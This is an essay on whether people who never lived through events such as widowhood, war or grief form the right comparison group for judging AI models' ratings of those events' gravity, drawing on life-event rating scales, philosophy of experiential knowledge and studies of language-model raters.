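# People who never lived through an event as the comparison group for AI judgments of its gravity

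## What does it mean to judge the gravity of a life event, and who does the judging?

Judging the gravity of a life event means estimating how serious it is for the person it happens to. When a spouse dies, one judge is the widow. The writer Joan Didion lost her husband to a heart attack in 2003, and in her memoir about the following year she called grief "a place none of us know until we reach it" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2013). Another judge is someone who has never lost a partner but has a view of how bad it must be. A language model, a computer program that produces text, can also be a judge. It will answer with a number when a user asks how serious widowhood is on a scale from 0 to 100.

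For decades, psychologists have relied on people who have never lost a partner to judge the gravity of that loss. Some people argue that an AI model cannot judge the loss of a husband because it has never had one, but these raters have not lived through the event either. In *The social readjustment rating scale*, Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2023) had 540 mostly British adults rate a standard list of life events. They rated the death of a spouse or life partner highest, at an average of 86.8 out of 100. Only 16 of the 540 described themselves as widowed or as having lost a life partner, though a few others may have lost one and since remarried.

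The question matters because developers now build systems meant to act on human values. Anthropic (2026), for instance, trains its Claude models toward the values in a written constitution. Such a system has to weigh harms against each other, and if it misjudges how grave they are for the people who suffer them, it can follow its stated values faithfully and still set the wrong priorities.

### Ratings, rankings and trade-offs

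*Gravity* is how serious an event is for the person it happens to, as a judge expresses it in a rating, a ranking or a trade-off. These formats provide different amounts of information.

A rating is a number on a scale. Wallace and colleagues fixed marriage at 50 and had people rate every other event from 0 to 100 relative to it. This gives everyone a common reference point, but one person's 80 may still mean the same as another's 65. A ranking avoids this problem because the judge only puts events in order, but it doesn't show how far apart they are. If someone ranks the death of a spouse above divorce, and divorce above moving house, we can't tell whether they consider divorce nearly as bad as the death or nearly as harmless as the move.

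A trade-off measures how grave something is by how much the judge would give up to avoid it. Health economists describe ten years of life with some condition, say severe asthma, and ask how many of those years a person would give up to spend the rest in full health. Someone who would give up two treats eight healthy years as worth ten with asthma, so the condition gets a value of 8/10, or 0.8, where 1 is full health. The answer also depends on how much the person cares about living long, which has nothing to do with asthma. The method also suits lasting conditions better than single events such as a death.

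It is still unclear what the judge should have in mind. Older lists of life events treat gravity as the amount of practical change an event brings, and give each event one fixed weight. *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* disputes both assumptions. A betrayal in a close relationship may change nothing in a person's daily routine at first and still be among the most damaging things that happen to them. Widowhood also varies in gravity, since a spouse's death at ninety after a long illness differs from one that leaves a parent alone with small children.

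The researchers George Brown and Tirril Harris rated the gravity of events in light of the person's circumstances. They called this contextual threat, which *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions* quotes them as defining by "what most people would be expected to feel" in a particular set of circumstances and with a particular biography. Raters ignore what the respondent says about his or her own reaction. In the study *Stressful Life Events and Reward Processing in Adults*, interviewers collected the facts of each event and avoided asking how it felt. Research assistants wrote the interviews up as short accounts and deleted any mention of feelings that had slipped in. A team of two to four raters then scored severity on a five-point scale, using a manual with more than 5,000 worked examples. Pairs of raters agreed well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where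 1 is complete) between 0.74 and 0.78. Judging gravity from a written account of someone else's experience is therefore an established research practice, and a language model works from the same kind of material.

### What one person felt, and what it is like

Contextual threat ratings deliberately exclude the respondent's own reaction, because predicting what a particular person felt is a separate task. For example, a widow may feel mostly relief. A high rating for the death of a spouse can still be correct, because it concerns people in her circumstances generally, but a prediction that she felt mostly distress would be wrong.

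*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) tested how well people's own reports of post-traumatic stress can be predicted from interview transcripts. Two expert raters read 187 transcripts and estimated the severity of each speaker's symptoms. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the scores the speakers had given themselves on a symptom questionnaire, accounting for about a fifth of the variation between people. OpenAI's GPT-5 did significantly better. Yet the two experts agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.96. Judges can agree on how severe someone's symptoms seem and still differ widely from what the person reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right about any individual.

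The philosophers David Lewis and L. A. Paul deny that anyone can learn what an event is like from the inside by being told. Lewis gave the example that you do not know what a skunk smells like until you smell one. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, contrasts this view with what people ordinarily do. People who have never fought read Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to find out. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never gone to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans, and it seems odd to insist that she has learned nothing about what war is like.

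Cath's later book, *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), grades this knowledge as gold, silver or bronze. Gold knowledge comes from having had the experience, and silver from building on a similar one. For example, an ambulance officer might draw on having dealt with shock and terrible injuries to imagine combat. Bronze knowledge comes from testimony, stories or theories alone. A language model could reach bronze at most on this scale.

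Rating gravity seems to require only bronze-level knowledge. A person who has never broken a bone can know that a broken hip is worse than a broken finger. But not everyone agrees that people can judge an experience without knowing how it feels. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Paul holds that descriptions of durian, a pungent fruit, convey neither how it tastes nor how you will value the taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes the death of someone close among the experiences whose feel nobody can predict, even when the death is expected. If descriptions can't convey the value of an experience any better than its feel, testimony might not convey gravity either. However, Paul's claim is about the value an experience will have for you, while a gravity rating is about how serious an event is for the people it happens to. Reports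 from many of those people are direct evidence of that seriousness.

### The people in the comparison

An *experiencer* is a person who has lived through the event being judged. A *non-experiencing rater* judges the event without having lived through it. Both labels depend on the event, so a widow who has never been to jail is an experiencer of widowhood and a non-experiencing rater of jail.

*Pooled raters* are all the human raters averaged together, whether or not they lived through the event. Most published averages are pooled, and the mix of raters who did and didn't live through the event varies from one event to the next. Wallace and colleagues asked their raters how much each rating was based on personal experience, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The average was 83.4 for Christmas and 17.7 for the death of a spouse, for which the median was zero. The pooled rating for the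 death of a spouse is therefore close to a rating by people who never experienced it. If all 16 people who reported losing a partner had rated it 20 points higher, the average across all 540 raters would have risen by about 0.6.

*Testimony* is what experiencers say or write about the event, whether it reaches the judge directly or at second hand. Experiencers themselves point out its limits. *Joan Didion Wrote About Grief Like No One Else Could* (Gutterman, 2021) quotes Didion as needing "more than words to find the meaning" of her husband's death. *Related experience* is experience of something similar or milder from which a person can extrapolate, and it is the basis for Cath's silver grade. Non-experiencing raters usually have plenty of it. The British raters who drew so little on their own lives for the death of a spouse averaged 73.1 for the death of a close family member. Many of them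 had lost a parent or grandparent and could extrapolate from that.

A *control group* is a comparison group that shares the feature under test, so that researchers can separate its effect from others. The feature here is the lack of lived experience of the event. If a model rates widowhood differently from widows, researchers who compare it only with widows can't tell whether the gap comes from never having lost a spouse or from something else peculiar to the model. People who have never lost a spouse are the natural control group because they share that lack of experience but not the model's other peculiarities. They are still an imperfect control, because they have related experience and the model has none.

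### Where a model's judgments come from

A developer first trains a language model on text, in a stage called pretraining. Given a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make what the author wrote more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Predicting how a widow's account continues takes some grasp of how people write about such losses, including what they compare them with, how long they say the worst of it lasted, and which other troubles they call trivial by comparison.

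Some of the text that AI models train on is testimony from people who lived through the event. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 says the training text comes partly from physical texts and partly from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists the blog host blogspot.com among the archive's most frequent domains. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned Common Crawl corpus into 24 formats, one of which covers comment sections and discussion forums. Some people write in such places about losing a husband or wife. But Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media and anything a widow writes in a private support group. It does include novels, advice columns and textbooks by people who never lost a spouse.

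In the second stage of training, people usually compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic's summary lists this kind of preference data among its training material. The people who compare answers about grief need not have grieved themselves. A finished model's rating of widowhood therefore draws on accounts by widowed people, writing by everyone else, and the preferences of raters whose own losses usually go unrecorded.

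Language models also differ from one another in their judgments. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 openly available models with different prompts and scoring rules to build 880 automated raters, and applied them to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5 percent. A result from one model with one prompt should therefore not be treated as a result about language models in general.

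### Same order, same level

Two basic measures describe how well one set of ratings agrees with another. *Correlation* measures whether the two sets rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one set reverses the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Some versions use only the order of the events. Kendall's tau, for example, is the share of event pairs that the two sets order alike minus the share they order oppositely. The *average difference* measures how far apart the two sets are in level. It is the average size of the gap between an event's two ratings, regardless of which is higher.

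The following numbers are invented. The experiencers in each row are people who have lived through that row's event.

| Event | Experiencers | Non-experiencing raters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | 90 | 84 | 70 |
| Losing a job | 60 | 54 | 40 |
| Moving house | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Average difference from experiencers | – | 6 | 20 |

The model's ratings have the same order and spacing as the experiencers' ratings, so the correlation between them is 1, even though the model rates every event 20 points too low. The average difference, in turn, doesn't show whether a judge distinguishes between events. A judge who rated every event 60, including a death and a house move, would be off by 30, 0 and 30 points, which also averages 20.

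Real ratings can also shift in level while mostly keeping their order. Wallace and colleagues compared their new weights with the original ones from 1967 and found a tau of 0.75, so roughly seven pairs of events in eight kept their order, but the sum of the weights rose from 1,466 to 1,871. The level matters when someone acts on a threshold. In Lin's study, the number of people a model flagged as depressed depended on how far it over-rated symptoms on average.

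The last term, *excess distance*, is the average difference between a model's ratings and experiencers' ratings, minus the average difference between non-experiencing raters' ratings and experiencers' ratings. In the table it is 20 minus 6, or 14 points. This is the part of the model's error that people who never lived through the events do not share. Correlation would not show it, because the model's ratings and the non-experiencing raters' ratings both correlate perfectly with the experiencers'.

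## If people judge events they never lived through, is lived experience unnecessary?

Most people who rate widowhood for psychologists have never lost a partner, which suggests an argument in defence of language models:

1. Some people who never lived through an event judge its gravity about as well as people who did.
2. They do it from testimony.
3. So living through an event is not necessary for judging its gravity.
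4. Language models have testimony too.
5. So not having lived through an event is not by itself a reason to distrust a model's judgment of it.

To test whether people who never lived through an event judge its gravity about as well as people who did, researchers compare how the two groups rate losses, wars and illnesses. To count as judging about as well, the first group's ratings have to match across many events and circumstances, not just for one event.

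If even one person can judge an event well without having lived through it, then living through that event is not necessary for judging it. This conclusion doesn't extend to other events, though. Good ratings of widowhood by people who never married provide little evidence about whether outsiders can judge torture or psychosis.

Even if lived experience is unnecessary for judging an event well, its absence could still be a reason to distrust a judge. A few people without a pilot's licence could land a plane, but a passenger who learns that the pilot has no licence has good reason to worry. Similarly, it could be that some people judge well without lived experience but those who lack it usually judge worse. The opening premise therefore supports the conclusion only if it is true of people without the experience in general, not just a gifted few.

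The weakest step in the argument is the claim that these people judge from testimony, because they also have related experience. If a man who has never lost a wife judges the gravity of widowhood accurately, he may be relying on what widows have told him, on his own smaller losses, or on both. A model has only the testimony. The argument therefore applies to models only if people's judgments depend mainly on testimony, or if a very large amount of testimony can replace what related experience adds.

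Models do have testimony, but it is incomplete. In *A Sorrow Shared is a Sorrow Halved*, Hoppe (2017) interviewed Dutch families of people who developed dementia before the age of 65. One woman, Franka, dressed her husband in a suit and took him to the hairdresser, so people in the village told her how good he looked and not to make a fuss. Her care hid the illness that made caring for him so hard. Her daughter Thamara told Hoppe after the first interview that she had once pressed a pillow onto her father's face for a few seconds, thinking she would release him from his suffering. In the second interview she said she had only considered it. Someone who read only one of these accounts would form a different picture from someone who read only the other. Models have to judge from incomplete evidence like this, but so did the villagers.

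### Which experience a judge might need

People who say that judging an event requires experience may mean experience of that event, so that only the widowed can judge widowhood. They may mean experience of a similar event, so that a judge must have lost someone, though not necessarily a spouse. Or they may mean any felt experience, so that a judge must have felt pain, fear or sadness at some point.

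In *Knowing What It's Like*, the philosopher Andrew Lee imagines three professors who study colour. Professor Rainbow has normal colour vision and can picture scarlet vividly. Professor Gray sees only in shades of grey. Professor Black is as expert as Gray but has no eyes and has never seen anything. Lee argues that Gray grasps what seeing scarlet is like less exactly than Rainbow but better than Black. For example, Gray can try to imagine scarlet and work out that seeing it is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet. On this view, as on Cath's, knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees.

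A person who has buried a parent but never a spouse is in Gray's position with respect to widowhood. When such people judge widowhood well, they show that a judge doesn't need to have lived through that particular event, but not that a judge could do without any experience of loss. People born blind or unable to feel pain are a better test of whether a judge needs to have had the kind of experience being judged.

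Even Professor Black has felt pain and heard music. A model that feels nothing would have less experience to draw on than any of the three professors. (Whether models feel anything is disputed, but the complaint against them rests on the assumption that they don't.) Human raters can't show whether judging gravity requires any felt experience, because they all have plenty. The only direct test is to check the ratings of a judge that plausibly has none.

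A lack of felt experience might impair ratings less than descriptions. Lee, in *Objective Phenomenology*, argues that a person can understand facts about how experiences are structured without having had experiences of that kind. How a grief or pain feels is not a fact of this sort, but it seems plausible that "this grief lasts longer than that one" is, and perhaps "this pain is more intense than that one" is too. If so, ranking events by gravity might take less experience than knowing what they are like. But Lee's argument concerns someone who lacks one kind of experience, and extending it to a judge that lacks every kind is a further step.

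### What Mary learns when she leaves the room

The best-known case for the importance of experience is a story the philosopher Frank Jackson told in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From textbooks and black-and-white lectures she learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision. One day she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what seeing red is like, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. Kind (2018) notes in *What Imagination Teaches* that most philosophers who reject that conclusion still agree that Mary could not have known what red is like while in the room. Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett are among the few who disagree.

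David Lewis agreed about Mary. In a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, he used Vegemite, a yeast spread, to make the same point as his skunk example, but allowed that you could know the taste without tasting it if something else produced in you the same experience or traces of it.

Lewis (1988) argues in *What Experience Teaches* that people who haven't had an experience lack certain abilities, not a fact. Someone who tastes Vegemite gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the taste. On Lewis's view, a widow can recall her grief and recognise it when it returns, and a person who has never lost a spouse can't. But her advantage is not extra information about how serious the loss was, so a person without her abilities could in principle rate its gravity well.

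A critic who uses Lewis against raters without lived experience must also assume that people can rate an event only by imagining it. Some raters probably do this, asking themselves how they would feel. Others may rely on what they have heard. Someone who has never broken a leg, for example, might remember that three friends needed months to walk properly again. Lewis's point is also easy to overstate. In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz argues that almost everyone who writes about Lewis misreads him as denying that knowledge of facts is involved at all.

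L. A. Paul applies the story of Mary to turning points in ordinary lives. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about choices such as whether to have a child. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* quotes her definition of an epistemically transformative experience as one that teaches you something you could not have learned without having that kind of experience. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your point of view so much that even your core preferences may change. In a 2025 interview on The Tim Ferriss Show, *L.A. Paul Transformative Experiences*, she compared such experiences to seeing red after hearing all about it, because words cannot convey everything in the experience.

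Paul's definition deliberately refers to a *kind* of experience. Eating one more strawberry, even an unusually sweet one, doesn't teach you what a new kind of experience would. So she does not hold that a judge needs experience of this very event, and people who judge widowhood well after other losses are no counterexample to her view. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new kind. Kind's example is a climber who has been up Kilimanjaro and has used ice axes and oxygen masks. Everest is only another mountain for that climber, yet people who attempt it often say that it changed their lives and that they could not have understood it beforehand. Similarly, whether Paul's argument applies to a woman who has already lost both parents depends on whether losing a husband would be a new kind of experience for her, and it is hard to see what would settle that.

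Paul also questions whether the testimony is reliable. In her 2019 summary of *Transformative Experience*, a person has to decide whether to become a vampire and can consult only vampires. They may lie, and the change may have distorted their minds. The second problem can apply even to an honest widow, since a great loss may change what she cares about and therefore how she describes the loss. Health researchers face the same problem when patients and healthy people disagree about how bad an illness is.

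### Rosaldo and the rage in grief

Mary and the vampires are invented, but the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo has described a real case in which he himself heard accurate testimony about grief and missed its weight. He and his wife, Michelle Rosaldo, lived for thirty months among the Ilongots, a people of about 3,500 in the hills of northern Luzon in the Philippines. When he asked older men why they cut off human heads, they told him that they did it out of rage that came from grief, and that throwing away the head let them throw away their anger. In *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, Rosaldo (1989) admits that he dismissed these answers as too simple.

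Looking for a deeper explanation, he suggested to an Ilongot man named Insan in 1974 that the victim's death cancelled out the death of the killer's relative. Insan replied that somebody could think such a thing, but that he and other Ilongots did not. The Ilongot word for the feeling was *liget*. According to Michigan Public's *Invisibilia: A Man Finds an Explosive Emotion Locked in a Word* (2017), trying to define it was like trying to describe blue without ever having seen it.

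That same year, a six-month-old baby died. It was the seventh child its father had lost. Soon afterwards the father became an evangelical Christian, and Rosaldo assumed he hoped this would prevent more deaths in the family. An Ilongot friend snapped at Rosaldo that he had missed the point. Martial law had made headhunting impossible, so the father could no longer vent his rage that way and needed another way to cope with his grief. Rosaldo put this explanation in a book in 1980. Looking back, he found the words so apt that he wondered how he had written them without appreciating their force.

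In October 1981 Michelle Rosaldo lost her footing on a mountain trail and fell about 65 feet to her death. Her husband, Renato Rosaldo, writes that he became enraged as soon as he found her body. He began to grasp what the Ilongots had told him about grief and rage only after that, some fourteen years after he first wrote it down.

Rosaldo's case is harder for the argument than Mary's. He uses the "force" of an emotion to mean both its intensity and how much follows from it, which is close to gravity. He had correctly recorded what people said about grief but still underestimated what it does to them, so he was missing more than how the emotion feels.

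Yet the Ilongots' testimony was good enough that a reader with no theory to defend might have believed it, and Rosaldo says their statement reveals a great deal if taken at face value. But anthropologists at the time favoured elaborate symbolic explanations over one-line answers, and he thinks that upper-middle-class Anglo-American culture tends to ignore the anger in grief. His inexperience may have been the main cause of his mistake, but we can't separate it from these other causes using one man's history.

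Rosaldo's account also fits badly with the idea that only experience of the event itself counts. His brother had died in 1970, and going through that with their parents gave him some insight into what it is for a parent to lose a child. He drew on that insight when he described the Ilongot father, but this related experience gave him only a partial understanding. What the Ilongots had told him about anger, which he had not fully understood, later helped him recognise and make sense of his own rage. He does not think his anger was the same as theirs, and he compares the two to circles that partly overlap.

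### Building up from milder experience

The philosopher David Hume held that our simple ideas are copies of things we have sensed, but he allowed an exception. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he imagined someone who has seen every shade of blue except one. If the shades were arranged from darkest to lightest, this person would notice a gap, and Hume thought that imagination could supply the missing shade. He considered the case too unusual to change his general rule.

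People may judge unfamiliar losses in much the same way, by placing them among losses they know. But Hume's person has seen the shades on either side of the missing one. The British raters put the death of a spouse at the top of their list, so a person who has never lost a spouse usually has only milder losses to work from and has to extrapolate from those, as Rosaldo did when he drew on his brother's death.

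Kind thinks people can go quite far through *imaginative scaffolding*, which means adding to, subtracting from and modifying experiences they have had. Someone who has loved parents, friends and a dog might use those experiences to imagine the love a parent feels for a child, which Paul says nobody can know in advance. Kind argues that imagining is a skill, and that people who call parental love unimaginable have often tried for only a few minutes, which is no better a test than deciding a piano piece is unplayable after a few minutes of practice. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* likewise criticizes Paul's strict definition for bypassing the more interesting question of how people can educate their imaginations.

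One of Kind's impressive examples is Temple Grandin, a designer of equipment for handling cattle. Grandin ran her designs in her mind from a cow's point of view, and they worked as she had predicted even though experienced handlers doubted them. Her predictions could be tested by using the equipment, but nobody can check an imagined feeling that way. Kind also reports that the few people in her audiences who had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children said they had got it about right. This is weak evidence, because they were remembering their predictions after becoming parents.

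A remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests where scaffolding may fail. Having coffee with someone is not transformative, and neither is having dinner afterwards, but at the end of a decades-long relationship people realise they could not have imagined at the start what the bond would be like. Someone who has never had such a bond has to imagine it first and then imagine losing it, so errors in the first step carry over into the second.

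Kind concedes that Mary may be an exception, because scaffolding needs parts to build with and a colour may not have any. Grief has parts, including sorrow, anger, loneliness and practical worries, and most adults have felt some version of each. This helps human raters who never lived through the event, but it doesn't obviously help a model, because all these methods start from something the person has felt.

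Cath's account is more favorable to a judge who has only testimony. He allows that bronze knowledge, the kind that comes from testimony, stories or theories alone, can be better or worse. Suppose two people have studied what combat feels like without having been through anything similar. One has read only about the bad feelings, while the other also knows that some soldiers feel elation. Cath says the second person knows more about what war is like. By that standard, a model trained on thousands of accounts of a loss could have a lot of bronze knowledge about it.

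Testimony can also correct mistakes that related experience causes. Cath discusses a white person who tries a simulation of everyday racism and concludes that such acts are not that bad. This person misjudges their gravity after experiencing something similar, because they lack the knowledge and past experiences that would show what the acts mean to people who regularly face them. Hoppe cites a similar point that people who have had headaches may think they understand chronic headaches, but people with chronic headaches disagree. A judge that has never had a headache can't make this mistake by extrapolating from its own, though it can still pick up the mistake from people who did.

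Anthropologists also disagree about whether understanding an experience requires having lived it. In Hoppe's review of the debate, Sylvie Fainzang argues against Rosaldo that a researcher who has never been an alcoholic can still imagine and reconstruct what alcoholism is like. Unni Wikan agrees that the researcher doesn't need to have had the same experience, but says they must be regularly present in the other person's world and take part in it. Hoppe adds that understanding grows through dialogue, in which people can confirm or reject what the listener has made of their words. Rosaldo's Ilongot friend rejected his interpretation by snapping at him. In pretraining, a model's only correction comes from the words the author wrote next, so a widow whose account it trains on can't tell it that it has misunderstood her.

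### Somebody had to live through it

Critics can accept that outsiders learn from testimony and still insist that experience comes first. According to this dependence objection, a rater who never lived through an event, or a model, merely borrows from people who did. The premise that experience comes first is correct. If nobody had been to war, for example, there would be no testimony about what it is like and nothing reliable for anyone else to learn from.

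It doesn't follow that every judge must have lived through the event. In Cath's everyday example of testimony, Sarah knows that a play starts at eight and tells Sam, who then knows it too. Someone had to find out the starting time, but it didn't have to be Sam. Cath recognises that knowledge of what an experience is like may not pass between people so easily. To judge gravity, it is enough if what does pass on includes how serious the event was.

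The objection does limit the use of borrowed judgments. If widows and people who never lost a spouse disagree about widowhood, the second group's view should not normally overrule the first's, and neither should a model's. Cath recommends deference to people who have had an experience, while arguing that others can learn something about it. Faults in testimony also spread to everyone who relies on it. Suppose widowed people rarely mention their anger because their friends don't want to hear about it. Their neighbours will then underestimate the anger, and so will a model trained on what widowed people wrote. The neighbours and the model may agree closely, but their agreement won't reveal the error.

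People don't always write the most about what matters most to them. Rosaldo asks whether people describe in the most detail the things they care about most, and the Ilongots explained the force behind their headhunting in a single line. A model trained on text gets far more words about some experiences than about others. If it treated the amount of writing as a sign of importance, it would underrate experiences that people mention briefly or keep to themselves. A human rater could make the same mistake, but may have seen someone go silent about such an experience.

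The difference between people and models is clearest when an event is new. In the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease, hardly anyone has described what it is like to have it. A healthy person can extrapolate from their own past illnesses, while a model can extrapolate only from what people have written about other illnesses. That may work well, but it is a different process, so accurate judgments by people who never had the disease would not guarantee accurate judgments by models.

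### Repeating that it is terrible

A rater may also call bereavement terrible only because everyone else does. A ten-year-old who has never thought about marriage could put the death of a spouse at the top of a list. The convention objection is that such a rater gives the correct rating but understands nothing about the event, having only learned what one is supposed to say.

The objection clearly applies to models. They train on condolence messages, advice columns and novels in which losing a husband or wife is a catastrophe, and a model could rate the loss as grave without understanding why. But people do this too. Rosaldo, a skilled observer who had spent years with the people he was writing about, did it when he described the grieving father. He says that some rituals offer little more than platitudes, and that even a careful study of the two funerals at which he was a chief mourner would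 reveal very little about bereavement. People who lived through the event can also do it, as when a widow fills in a questionnaire with what she thinks widows are expected to feel.

For a rating alone, repeating a convention may be good enough. If the conventional view of widowhood grew out of what many widowed people said, a rater who repeats it will give roughly the right number. But such a rater can't tell when the convention is wrong. In the culture Rosaldo describes, conventional wisdom usually denies the anger in grief, so a rater who knew only the convention would leave it out. Therapists in that culture, however, encourage bereaved people to talk about their anger in detail.

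High ratings for the most famous misfortunes are therefore poor evidence of understanding, whoever gives them. Ratings of events that most people can't already picture are better evidence. Thamara told Hoppe that if you say your father has cancer, everybody has a picture in their head, and her mother added that with dementia people don't. A rater who could work out from the facts of the case what dementia at 57 does to a family would be doing more than repeating a stock phrase. Asking a rater to compare two cases of the same event also tests understanding. Knowing the commonplace that widowhood is terrible isn't enough to judge whether it is worse for a woman of thirty with a baby or for a woman of seventy who has lost her only companion.

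Lee and Lim (2024) looked for the same gap between fluent words and usable knowledge in a simpler domain. Their paper, *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, compares language models to Mary because they learn about writing without seeing or hearing it. One model correctly described the letter H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal one, but wrongly answered that its top half does not mirror its bottom half. The paper also tested six models on ten sorting tasks that are easy for people who can see or hear words, such as spotting rhymes or a stray capital letter. The models averaged between 45 and 60 percent, where guessing would give 50.

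Those models are long out of date, and even then the result was less clear-cut than the comparison with Mary suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had trained on images as well as text, did much better, and Lee and Lim could not fully explain why. The models also received text in chunks that often contain several letters, which can make spelling hard to detect for reasons unrelated to feeling. Still, researchers can apply the same method to gravity by asking a model questions that the familiar description of an event doesn't already answer. They also need to ask people who never lived through the event. If those people fail on the same questions, the failure is not specific to models.

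## How closely do people who never lived through a loss or a war agree with those who did?

Psychologists have many ratings of the worst life events from people who never lived through them, but few studies have compared these with ratings from people who did. Agreement seems much closer when people rate a type of event, such as widowhood in general, than when they rate one particular person's loss.

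### How Holmes and Rahe built their scale

In 1967 Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published the Social Readjustment Rating Scale, a list of 43 life events with a weight for each. They wanted to predict who would fall ill, on the theory that adjusting to change strains the body. According to Wallace and colleagues, Holmes and Rahe got the weights from 394 people of varied age, class, education, religion and race. They gave marriage an arbitrary value of 500, had everyone rate the other events relative to it, then averaged the ratings and divided by ten.

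The death of a spouse was rated 100, divorce 73, a jail term 63 and a minor violation of the law 11. A researcher using the scale adds up the weights of everything that happened to a person over some period, often a year. Someone who had lost a spouse (100), moved house (20) and had trouble with the boss (23) would score 143. Rahe found that people with about 150 points tended to stay healthy over the following year, while those who fell ill had typically scored more than 300.

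Holmes and Rahe told their raters to use all their own experience and also what they had learned to be the case for others. They assumed, then, that a person could rate widowhood without having been widowed. But the raters combined experience and testimony in unknown proportions, so we can't tell from the weights alone how well people rate events they know only through testimony.

Holmes and Rahe asked raters how much practical change, or readjustment, an event requires, whether or not it is welcome, which is not quite the same as asking how grave it is. In the British update, pregnancy (64.7) ranks just above a major injury or illness (64.4), but few people would call a wanted pregnancy a worse misfortune than a serious illness. The difference between readjustment and gravity matters less near the top of the list, because a death or a jail term is rarely welcome. Even there, a high rating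 could mean that an event is hard to bear or only that it greatly disrupts daily life.

### What the British raters relied on

When Wallace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021, they also asked raters to show on a slider how much they had based each rating on personal experience. The averages for some of the events follow.

| Event | Rating (0–100) | Reliance on own experience (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
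| Death of a spouse or life partner | 86.8 | 17.7 |
| Detention in jail or other institution | 76.9 | 10.6 |
| Death of a close family member | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| Divorce | 67.9 | 25.5 |
| Death of a close friend | 64.1 | 40.3 |
| Foreclosure on a mortgage or loan | 62.4 | 11.0 |
| Losing a job | 61.0 | 46.8 |
| Christmas | 19.8 | 83.4 |

Most raters knew the two events at the top of the list only from other people. For jail, at least three-quarters of the raters said they had not relied on personal experience at all.

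Wallace and colleagues then checked, for each of 42 events, whether people who relied more on their own experience gave different ratings. They found a statistically significant link for 18 events. Chance alone would produce about two, so the link is probably real for many of the 18. Where it appeared, people who relied more on experience tended to rate the event higher, but the link was weak, with no coefficient (Kendall's tau) above 0.146. At that value, if two raters were picked at random and ties were left aside, the one who relied more on experience would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. Wallace and colleagues concluded that personal experience had not systematically biased the ratings.

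This is encouraging for people who judge from testimony, but the slider measures what raters based their ratings on, not whether they had lived through the event. For example, a divorced man who considers his own divorce unusually painless might follow the instructions, think mainly of his friends' divorces and set the slider to 20. He would count as having relied little on experience, even though he has been divorced.

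The coefficient can also be small despite a large difference when very few raters have had the experience. Suppose 16 of 536 raters had lived through an event and relied entirely on that experience, while the other 520 didn't rely on experience at all. Even if each of the 16 gave a higher rating than all of the other 520, tau would be only about 0.24. A coefficient of 0.1 for an event like jail is therefore compatible with a real difference between people who have been jailed and people who haven't.

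Before they reached the slider, the raters ticked which of the events had ever happened to them. Wallace and colleagues could therefore have directly compared the ratings of people who had been divorced, for example, with those of people who hadn't, but they reported only the correlations with the slider.

### Comparing the two groups directly

*Rating life events* (Alden, 1983) directly compared ratings from people who had and had not lived through an event. A hundred university students marked which of 40 events they had experienced and rated how much readjustment each event would require on a 20-point scale. They rated every event twice, once for themselves and once for a hypothetical average person. For most events, having lived through the event made no significant difference to the rating. Neither did the student's gender or whom the rating was for.

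That result fits the weak correlations in the British survey, but it comes from a small group of students, few of whom can have been through the gravest events. If ten of the hundred had experienced an event, the study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between their average rating and the others' only if it was nearly a full standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). In the British survey, the standard deviation for the gravest events was more than 20 points out of 100. Alden's finding therefore rules out very large differences for common events, but not moderate ones.

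Alden also found that, where groups differed, the students applied shared norms more consistently when rating other people's reactions than when rating their own. This suggests that some of the agreement between people with and without an experience comes from a common idea of how the average person reacts, as the convention objection predicts.

Age offers another rough comparison, because older people have had more time to go through most of the events on the list. Wallace and colleagues published separate ratings for people under 30 and people over 60. For several events that the older group is much more likely to have lived through, the two groups barely differ:

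- Retirement averaged 50.2 among the under-30s and 48.6 among the over-60s.
- The death of a spouse or life partner averaged 85.7 among the under-30s and 85.9 among the over-60s.
- A son or daughter leaving home averaged 40.9 among the under-30s and 41.6 among the over-60s.

Retirement is the most informative of these, since few people under 30 can have retired and many of the over-60s had. The younger group could apparently learn from parents, grandparents or general knowledge roughly how big a change it is.

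The groups do differ on the death of a close friend, which the under-30s rated at 69.7 and the over-60s at 57.1. Perhaps people who have lost several friends have learned that they can carry on, and younger people overestimate the loss. But the two groups may also be picturing different deaths, in which case both ratings could be right. A 22-year-old thinks of a friend of 22, whose death would be a shock, while a 75-year-old may think of someone who had been ill for years.

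Foreclosure shows the opposite pattern, at 55.2 for the under-30s and 67.1 for the over-60s. Hardly anyone of any age relied on personal experience of foreclosure, so such experience is unlikely to explain the gap. Related experience might, because older people are more likely to have owned a home and to know what losing it would involve.

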